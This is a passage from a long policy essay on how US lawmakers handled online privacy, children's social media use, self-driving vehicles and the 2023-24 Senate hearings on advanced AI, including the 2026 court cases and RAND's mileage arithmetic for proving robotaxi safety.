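Two commissioners disagreed. Orson Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* and objected to replacing self-regulation with government rules. His objection had some support, since the share of sites with some kind of privacy notice had risen from 14 percent to 88 percent in two years. Thomas Leary took a middle position in his statement to the Senate (2000). He thought a clear notice would usually be enough, and that any law should cover shops and mail-order firms as well as websites.

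The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing three days after the report, though CBS News doubted that Congress was serious. Members introduced several bills but passed none. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously. The committee approved a privacy bill by Ernest Hollings of South Carolina in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. Twenty years later a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it did not become law either.

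Congress passed no online privacy law in 2000, and the question stayed pending for more than two decades. The FTC could punish companies that broke their own privacy promises, but a company that promised nothing had little to fear. Opponents of a law mostly argued that it would cost too much and that self-regulation was working, and few needed to argue that the loss of privacy was inevitable.

### Why the children's law stops at 13

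The FTC's 1998 survey of more than 1,400 websites led it to recommend that sites get parents' consent before collecting information from children. Four months later, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13, as part of a huge spending bill.

Ed Markey, then a Massachusetts congressman and later a senator, had wanted the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) to cover everyone up to 16. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," he said of the age limit of 13 in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*, a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article whose interview with him is summarised in IAPP's *COPPA in need of update, increased age requirement*. Young e-commerce companies resisted a higher limit, and civil-liberties groups feared that a consent rule would keep teenagers from information about contraception and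 abortion. The civil-liberties objection was serious, because a 15-year-old may need the very information that a parent would block. But *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens*, a 2021 post on the privacy lawyers' blog Ad Law Access, found the reason for choosing 13 unclear.

Teenagers' data is the clearest example here of a question that legislators dropped. Markey raised it, but the law left it out, and the best-known explanation is a recollection from two decades later. Congress struck a bargain and left little public record of the arguments behind it. Nobody appears to have told Markey that the collection of teenagers' data was inevitable.

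The law's knowledge requirement mattered at least as much as its age limit of 13. A site not aimed at children has to comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes how general services could avoid knowing by not asking for users' ages. Other services asked, and millions of children lied. A limit of 16 with the same requirement would probably have led more children to lie.

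*COPPA 2.0* (Szoka and Thierer, 2009) argued that extending COPPA to teenagers would bring privacy, child safety, free speech and anonymity into conflict. A site that must keep out or protect 15-year-olds has to check adults' ages too. Markey introduced bills to cover teenagers anyway, and they repeatedly died in committee.

### Feeds that nobody had built

Congress could not have considered endless feeds of recommended posts in 1996, because they did not yet exist. Researchers had software that suggested discussion posts by comparing readers' ratings, but its users were volunteers looking for something good to read. In 2006, Facebook introduced its News Feed and a designer devised infinite scroll, which loads more material as the user nears the bottom of a page. Instagram began ordering posts by predicted interest in 2016. Companies paid by advertisers had a reason to keep people looking,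 and by then they had the data to learn what held each person's attention.

Some of the worry about children predates social media. Congress limited advertising during children's television in 1990. In March 1996, a month after Section 230 became law, an advocacy group called the Center for Media Education reported that websites were using games and cartoon characters to get personal details from children. The report helped bring about COPPA, which addressed data collection, but it is not evidence that anyone foresaw a product tuned by experiments on millions of users.

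Congress took up the design of attention-holding products later, when most teenagers were already using them. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on persuasive technology in June 2019, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri then proposed banning infinite scroll and video autoplay. In 2022 Congress authorised federal research on how media affect children. Markey told the Senate that online life had grown beyond anything people thought about in 1998 (speech reproduced by Vote Smart, 2024).

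### Inevitabilism and the reply

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, gave the fullest account of how industry uses inevitability claims in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She uses "inevitabilism" to mean the doctrine that computers will connect, record and act on everything, regardless of what people want. She interviewed 52 data scientists and other specialists, and nearly all thought that talk of inevitability concealed commercial aims.

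Zuboff's strongest evidence is that people designed an alternative. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech planned an "Aware Home" full of sensors and assumed that its residents would own and control the data. Google began using its search records for targeted advertising after the dot-com crash, when its investors wanted revenue. On this account, Google made that choice under pressure, not because computers required it, and other companies copied it.

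The account explains the industry better than it explains Congress. She interviewed technologists, and she mainly blames the collapse of privacy legislation on the attacks of September 2001, after which the government wanted more data about people. Inevitabilism may have made the collapse easier to accept, but her evidence does not show that it changed any legislator's vote.

Defenders of the 1996 law object that accounts like hers undervalue what it made possible. *Overview of Section 230* (2021), from the technology think tank ITIF, credits the law with letting companies host what users write without the threat of constant litigation. Anyone who runs a review site, a small forum or a volunteer-written encyclopaedia depends on some protection of this kind. Civil-liberties groups add that without the law, platforms would delete criticism of anyone who threatened to sue. ITIF also points out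 that many complaints about political speech online are about the First Amendment, so repealing Section 230 would not address them.

These are good reasons for having a law of this kind, though they do not show that it had to be so broad. In 1998 Congress protected services from copyright liability only if they took down infringing material once the owner notified them. The European Union adopted a similar approach to illegal content in general in 2000, and social media services have operated there too. People abuse notice rules to silence critics, but Congress had more than one way to encourage useful services, and could have chosen one that helped Zeran.

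### Asking "whether" about children under 16

The Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first introduced in 2022, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to keep design features from contributing to harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Critics fear that companies would respond to this duty of care by hiding lawful material on sexuality or mental health. The bill would regulate how platforms treat minors, on the assumption that minors will use them.

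The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). The House sponsors had added provisions on privacy and data brokers to win Democratic support (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act, leaving the two chambers to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

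A separate Senate proposal, the Kids Off Social Media Act, addresses whether children should be on social media at all. It would bar children under 13 from having accounts and stop platforms from recommending content to anyone under 17. A 2024 Florida law set a higher minimum age, barring children under 14 from many platforms.

Australia was the first country to enforce such a limit nationally. In November 2024 its government introduced a bill to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The public had about a day to comment, and parliament passed the bill in little over a week. Legislators can decide whether to allow a use of technology just as hastily as they decide how fast to introduce it. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to enforce it, and those that systematically fail can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents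 face no penalty.

In the first official figures, the share of Australian under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share using a platform, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or made new ones. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine. The data showed no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, according to *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026).

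University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 over a similar period, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Depending on the platform, 15 to 19 percent of the adolescents reported using a fake account. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often one that asked them to state their age or submit a photo. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The rise among those the law did not cover suggests that the law may have slightly restrained use at 14 and 15, though the sample is small.

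Neither study measured whether children became happier or slept better, and three months is too short to tell. The law's defenders also don't need it to work perfectly. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compared it to the minimum drinking age. Plenty of teenagers drink despite that limit, but it still affects what shops sell, what parents allow and when most people start. The social media law may mainly affect children who were eight or nine in 2025 and have no account to lose. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar legislation without waiting for evidence of its effects.

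### Juries in 2026

In the United States the pressure came mostly from courts. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled users about the safety of its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. Lima-Strong (2026) calls both decisions watersheds in *Landmark verdicts could unleash new legal playbook over social media harms*. The Los Angeles award was only $6 million. *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (NewsRadio WFLA, 2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn it and that both companies appealed.

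Section 230 protects a company from liability for what other people post, so the lawyers sued over what the company itself did. In Los Angeles they alleged negligent product design, and in New Mexico they challenged the company's own statements. A federal appeals court had allowed this approach in 2021, when it let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, after a crash that killed three young men. Meta and YouTube argue that a feed can't be separated from the posts in it, because a feed without interesting posts would addict nobody. Higher courts may agree with them.

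Meta settled the largest case before a jury could decide it. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It will also cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours, limit displays of "like" counts and introduce stronger age checks. Congress had discussed similar rules on attention-holding design since 2019, but the settlement binds only Meta. In September another New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, including about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

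State attorneys general could bring these cases under existing general consumer-protection laws. The federal suit also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which COPPA forbids. The states had lacked evidence until 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. The states' investigation followed. Bereaved parents had been campaigning for years, but the documents let a jury compare what the company knew with what it had told the public.

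Judges and juries extended old rules to a new product while Congress was deadlocked, which gives some support to Gregory Dickinson's preference for existing law over new statutes. But this took until 2026 and depended on an insider leaking documents. An agency with the power to demand a company's research might have learned the same things years earlier.

### The cost of acting after adoption

Technology is harder to control when a legislature acts late, as Collingridge warned. Australia's regulator had to remove children from services that about six in seven of them were already using. Those children knew how the products worked and could borrow accounts from friends and older siblings. The age checks also reduce adults' anonymity, as Szoka and Thierer foresaw, and somebody has to hold the resulting data.

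Adoption also traps users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered more than a thousand American college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok on their own, but they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. They stayed in large part because they feared missing what others saw. TikTok looked unavoidable to each student, although many would have preferred a campus without it. Younger teenagers may differ from college students, but the result helps explain why parents who cannot keep one child offline might welcome a rule for all children.

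The companies had grown rich enough to absorb the penalties. Meta's $17 billion penalty equaled about a month of its 2025 revenue. The states' settlement also does little for adults who grew up with the earlier design. More than 2,400 similar lawsuits were pending in a California federal court after the March verdicts, according to Gulf Times' *What comes next after the social media trial verdicts*.

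Twenty years of waiting brought some knowledge, though less than one might expect. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, but accepted that it can harm some of them. By then nearly all teenagers used social media, so researchers had few non-users to compare them with. Australia's age limit may provide a comparison if enough children obey it.

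## Self-driving vehicles: how many, how soon, and on what proof

Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011, before any company sold rides in one. Winner thought that a society has the most latitude at that stage, and Nevada used it to allow the cars. Google wanted the law, and David Goldwater, then its lobbyist, steered it through the legislature, according to the Las Vegas Sun. It passed 36 to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate. In *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, Calo (2011) thought it was the first law to approve the technology, though he knew of no law that prohibited it.

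The Nevada Legislature's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013) states that the motor vehicle department "shall adopt regulations authorizing the operation of autonomous vehicles". The department had to set minimum safety standards and insurance requirements and restrict testing to particular areas. It could impose strict conditions but could not decide against driverless cars altogether. Florida, California and Michigan soon passed their own laws, and by 2017 carmakers wanted Congress to replace the increasingly varied state rules with a single federal one.

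### From 2,500 cars to 100,000

Federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, so they require equipment such as a steering wheel and a brake pedal. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without them needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2017 an exemption covered at most 2,500 cars a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House that summer, would have raised each manufacturer's limit to 25,000 cars in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 a year after that, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote* (2017).

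The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 54 votes to 0. On 6 September the House took it up under a procedure that allows no amendments, debated it for forty minutes and passed it by voice vote, according to LegiScan's *US HB3388* (2017). A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted. The change from unrecorded to recorded votes had helped opponents of the supersonic airliner in 1970 and 1971, but the self-driving bill met too little opposition in the House for anyone to insist on a recorded vote.

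The main dispute was over preemption. The bill barred states from enforcing their own rules on how a self-driving car is designed, built or performs unless those rules matched a federal standard. NHTSA had no standard for how well an automated system must drive, so there would have been none, state or federal, until it wrote one. States could still decide whether to permit self-driving cars on their roads, as the Los Angeles Times' *House passes bill to help self-driving cars hit the road sooner* (2017) explained, but only through their powers over areas such as registration and traffic, and without placing an "unreasonable restriction" on the cars.

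The National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017) records that governors, state legislators and state highway officials wrote to the House twice about the bill. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill*, Doris Matsui of California and Yvette Clarke of New York objected in committee that the bill did too little to let states and cities protect their own roads. Clarke wanted the restriction on states removed altogether. The committee debated these objections but kept the restriction.

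The bill told NHTSA to make companies certify that they had assessed the safety of their own systems, instead of requiring those systems to meet a driving standard. Aircraft makers also certify much of their own work, but the FAA has to approve the finished airplane.

### Why the Senate bill stalled

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, by voice vote on 4 October 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017). Floor time was short, so the bill's sponsors needed every senator's consent to pass it quickly. Consumer Watchdog reported that at least three Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Markey, refused. Feinstein said she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways", as quoted in Reason. In March 2018 five senators published a letter opposing the bill on safety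 and preemption grounds.

Four days after the date on that letter, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The next day, consumer groups asked the Senate to wait until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had finished investigating, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration of AV START* (2018).

Trial lawyers separately feared that preemption would block lawsuits under state law and that arbitration clauses in companies' terms would keep injured passengers out of court. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) blames the delay first on their lobbying. In December 2018 the committee's staff rewrote both provisions, and the lawyers' association said it could support the new wording, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless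 Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Blumenthal and Markey still thought the protections too weak, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

The bill's opponents did not dispute that the cars were coming. In November 2018, consumer groups wrote that they believed autonomous vehicles would one day bring safer and cleaner transportation, and asked for a smaller limit on exempt cars (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer Organizations Call on Senate to Include Vital Safeguards to Protect Consumers*, 2018). Their statement sounds more hopeful than resigned, but it left both sides arguing about how many cars to allow and how soon. Some supporters also warned that delay in the Senate would help developers in other countries.

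### The 94 percent

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and supporters of the bill usually added that human error caused 94 percent of crashes. Members and industry witnesses gave the 94 percent figure in the 2017 House hearings as a reason to move quickly. On the day of the House vote, the R Street Institute (2017), a free-market research group, combined the two figures in a statement and concluded that people were dying every day whom safely deployed driverless cars could have saved.

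The 94 percent figure comes from a survey that NHTSA ran between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of more than 5,000 crashes and assigned each one a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. A 2015 NHTSA memo reported that the critical reason lay with the driver in 94 percent of crashes. The memo warned against treating that reason as the cause of the crash, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. Similar figures had circulated for decades. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for internet law, listed a 1980 British study that gave 95 percent and a 2001 American one that gave 99.

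Suppose a driver turns left across a fast road where parked trucks hide oncoming traffic, and another car hits her. The investigator records that she misjudged the gap, so the crash counts among the 94 percent attributed to drivers. A traffic signal, a lower speed limit or a ban on parking near the junction might each have prevented it, but the survey assigns only one critical reason per crash, so it attributes almost no crashes to roads.

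The figure also counts mistakes that people made, not crashes that a computer would avoid. In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reexamined crashes from the same survey. They estimated that cars that saw perfectly and never got drunk or sleepy, but otherwise drove as people do, would prevent only about a third of them. The assumption that the cars would otherwise drive as people do is pessimistic, since a company can also program its cars to keep to the speed limit.

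Officials kept citing the 94 percent figure for years. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) notes that Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao used it on television in January 2018. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, pressed NHTSA to take it off its website, and explained in Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) that her investigators look at the whole system around a crash. NHTSA agreed in January 2022 to change the wording. A vaguer version of the claim is still in use. In February 2026 Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the House subcommittee on the subject, said that human error "is responsible for most crashes", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

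### How many miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, told the House subcommittee in February 2017 why test driving would not be enough to show whether a computer drives better than a person. A year earlier, she and her colleague Paddock had worked out the distances required in *Driving to Safety*, which started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

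At that rate, the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of getting through the mile without one is R = 1 − F. The chance of driving n miles with no deaths is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A company that wants 95 percent confidence has to drive so far that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. So Rⁿ = 0.05, and

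n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. That distance is roughly three divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. Cars with the average human death rate would have had about a 99 percent chance of doing the same, so the record was almost no evidence about whether Google's cars were less deadly.

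Driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Showing that the cars are better requires many more miles, and the number grows as the improvement gets smaller.

| What a company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed, counting deaths | Miles needed, counting reported injuries |
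|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, pilot projects, and regulations designed to be revised. The House bill's limit on exempt cars rose on a fixed schedule, regardless of the cars' safety record. NHTSA still had to find that an exempt car was at least as safe as the standards required, but a company with a few test cars had no way to show this about the risk of death.

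### What waiting costs

Later in 2017 Kalra published a result that supported the other side. She and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures, comparing the introduction of self-driving cars when they were slightly safer than the average driver with waiting many years until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example in which cars introduced in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer, save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while cars held back until 2040, when they are about 90 percent safer, save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future they modelled, and in the short run in most of them.

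Most of the gain comes from giving the early cars an extra twenty years to replace human drivers, during which the model assumes they improve as they cover more miles. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran Nuro, a self-driving company, and stated that he had no influence on the work. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

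One RAND study advises regulators to allow self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers. But the formula in the other, *Driving to Safety*, implies that a company would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10 percent improvement in the death rate. A regulator who followed the advice could not tell slightly safer cars from slightly more dangerous ones until long after they went on sale. The study that gives the advice also compares early self-driving cars only with later ones, and leaves out how many lives the same effort would save through lower speeds or better automatic brakes.

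Its main point still holds. When people are dying from the existing technology, slow approval has victims too, and Congress has to count them. Supporters of the supersonic airliner could not make that argument. But the argument fits poorly with a claim of inevitability, because it assumes that lawmakers can delay the technology.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving so that the two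 systems would not interfere. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television programme on a phone.

Uber's test cars had driven about three million miles, while human drivers average about one death per 92 million miles. One death is too few to establish a rate, but this one ended the assumption that test cars posed little danger to people outside them. Safety groups had asked Congress to require a "vision test" in which companies would show that a car could detect and respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but the House bill did not include one.

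The crash also raised the question of who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The NTSB partly blamed Arizona, whose governor had invited Uber to test there and whose agencies had barely supervised it. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

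### San Francisco, 2023

In August 2023 a California commission voted three to one to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire chief had complained that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then pulled over to the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. It was programmed to pull over after a collision, which makes sense in most cases, but a human driver would almost certainly have got out to look.

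Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented them. Cruise recalled its fleet, paid federal penalties over its crash reports, and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The 2017 House bill would have given Cruise a strong argument that states had no power to take its cars off the road over their performance.

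The investigation drew attention to remote staff, whom few passengers knew about. Cruise's chief executive confirmed that workers in remote offices helped its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. Hardly anybody had raised remote staff in Congress in 2017, when most test cars had a person inside. By February 2026 Congress was asking about them, and Waymo's safety chief told Markey at a Senate hearing that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines. Waymo says that these workers advise its cars but do not drive them, and that outside auditors have reviewed the arrangement. A rule would still have to settle how many cars one worker may help at once and what a car must do when the connection fails.

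### Jobs and traffic

Congress passed no self-driving vehicle law in 2017 or 2018, which left these questions open, but the drafters of the House and Senate bills were willing to leave some issues out. The House bill referred employment to an advisory council, which could study it and recommend action. Both bills excluded heavy trucks after lobbying by the Teamsters union. About two million Americans drive such trucks for a living, so the exclusion protected the largest group of drivers at risk but left their future unresolved. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

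The jobs question has returned as companies start to run trucks without drivers. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and litigation. In Congress, one committee handles how trucks operate and another handles how manufacturers design vehicles, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June. At the time, a bill in the House transportation committee proposed a federal framework for driverless trucks.

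The House bill left congestion to the states and ordered no study of it. A car that needs no driver can run errands empty, and its owner may not mind a longer trip. Mustapha Harb and colleagues at the University of California simulated this in 2018 by giving 13 San Francisco Bay Area households a free chauffeur for a week. The households' total car travel rose by 83 percent. Such a small experiment with a free driver is weak grounds for a forecast, but it shows why the effect on congestion should have been studied.

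Waymo replies that robotaxis could increase the number of crashes only by increasing total driving by more than 80 percent. That arithmetic is wrong, because the effect depends on the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving. If robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they add to the total when fewer than about one in every five or six of their miles replaces a human one. The actual share is probably higher, so Waymo is likely right that robotaxis won't increase crashes, but that doesn't address the congestion caused by the extra cars.

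### The record in 2026

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of RAND's 275 million. Across five areas they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Pedestrian injuries were lower by a similar proportion.

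Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, peer-reviewed methods, and data that anyone can download. The comparison covers only one company, leaves out freeways, and includes almost no driving in snow. Its human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Removing the drunk drivers would narrow a gap of 95 percent but could not come close to closing it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped.

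It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over this distance. At least two people have died in crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo car. Waymo was not to blame for those deaths, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the company would need well over 500 million miles to meet it. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The evidence on injuries came much as Kalra and Groves predicted, from letting cars drive before anyone could prove they were safe. States had allowed the cars in stages, and one state had barred a company that misled it.

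Some failures hardly appear in crash rates. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had passed stopped school buses. In 2026 one of its cars tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles, as ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026) recounts. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city has complained about robotaxi jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power cut. Because the cars share software, a fault that makes one misread a flooded road is in all of them, whereas a human driver who makes the same mistake endangers one car. A single software update can also fix every car.

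The Trump administration is loosening some rules and adding others. In Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026), NHTSA's head said the agency would "absolutely" consider allowing such cars. A week later, the same publication's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. No federal standard of that kind existed when the House voted to displace the states' own standards.

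A new SELF DRIVE Act, which would again preempt state laws, passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. The 2017 vote was 54 to 0. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as the new bill's co-sponsor and voted no, though she expected an eventual agreement. Dingell (2026) had told the subcommittee that each day of delay let China and other rivals "pull further ahead", so a legislator can accept the race argument and still vote against a bill because of its terms. A month earlier, Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, had called some of the proposals before the subcommittee "anti-consumer gifts to industry". Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, has introduced a narrower bill to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis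 blocking first responders* (2026). San Francisco's fire chief had complained three years earlier that the cars were getting in crews' way.

Meanwhile, states have become stricter. In 2017, Texas allowed driverless cars with few conditions and barred its cities from adding their own. It now requires companies to get a state authorisation, which officials can suspend.

Britain settled more of these questions before driverless cars were in general use. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a review of more than three years by the government's independent law reform bodies. Ministers must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher bar than Waymo's benchmark, an average that includes drunk drivers. An authorised company must answer for how each vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot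 be prosecuted for what the car does while it drives itself. A company with no one in the vehicle needs an operator's licence, which covers remote supervision. Withholding safety information from the regulator, as Cruise did in California, is a crime. The Act has no comparable provision for drivers' jobs. The government planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, so by late 2026 no company had yet had to show that its cars met the safety standard.

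## Advanced AI in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Senators began their hearings on advanced AI by admitting that Congress had acted too late on social media. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law opened a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, one of the Democrats who had held up the self-driving car bill, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. By September 2024 it had held six hearings, covering rules, principles, legislation, journalism, faked election material and the views of people who had worked at AI companies.

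*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from all six hearings. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of their testimony, most of them about three lines long, into themes. The method drew on Winner and on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who extended Bachrach and Baratz's account by arguing that power also works by shaping what people believe their interests to be. Leach therefore looked for assumptions about AI that rested on older ideas of progress or treated the industry's interests as the public's.

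### Who testified

Leach says witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives. But the paper's appendix lists a more mixed group of 21 witnesses.

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| University and technology industry | 2 |
| AI ethics research and technology industry | 1 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
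| Other academics | 4 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 witnesses had a past or present job in the industry, and several of them came as critics. The industry had more weight in the three hearings of 2023, which dealt with general rules for AI. Five of the nine witnesses at those hearings came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. No witness represented a trade union, although Blumenthal told the first hearing that the loss of millions of jobs was perhaps his biggest nightmare.

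### What the speakers took for granted

Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions, one of which was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the company's tools would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not.

Speakers at the hearings also claimed that AI was inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere. Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, telling the first hearing that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle".

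Leach calls the last assumption "AI nationalism", the belief that lightly regulated American companies carry the country's values into a contest with China. In Leach's account, the three assumptions support one another. Large expected benefits make present harms look worth bearing, inevitability makes refusal look pointless, and the contest with China makes refusal look disloyal.

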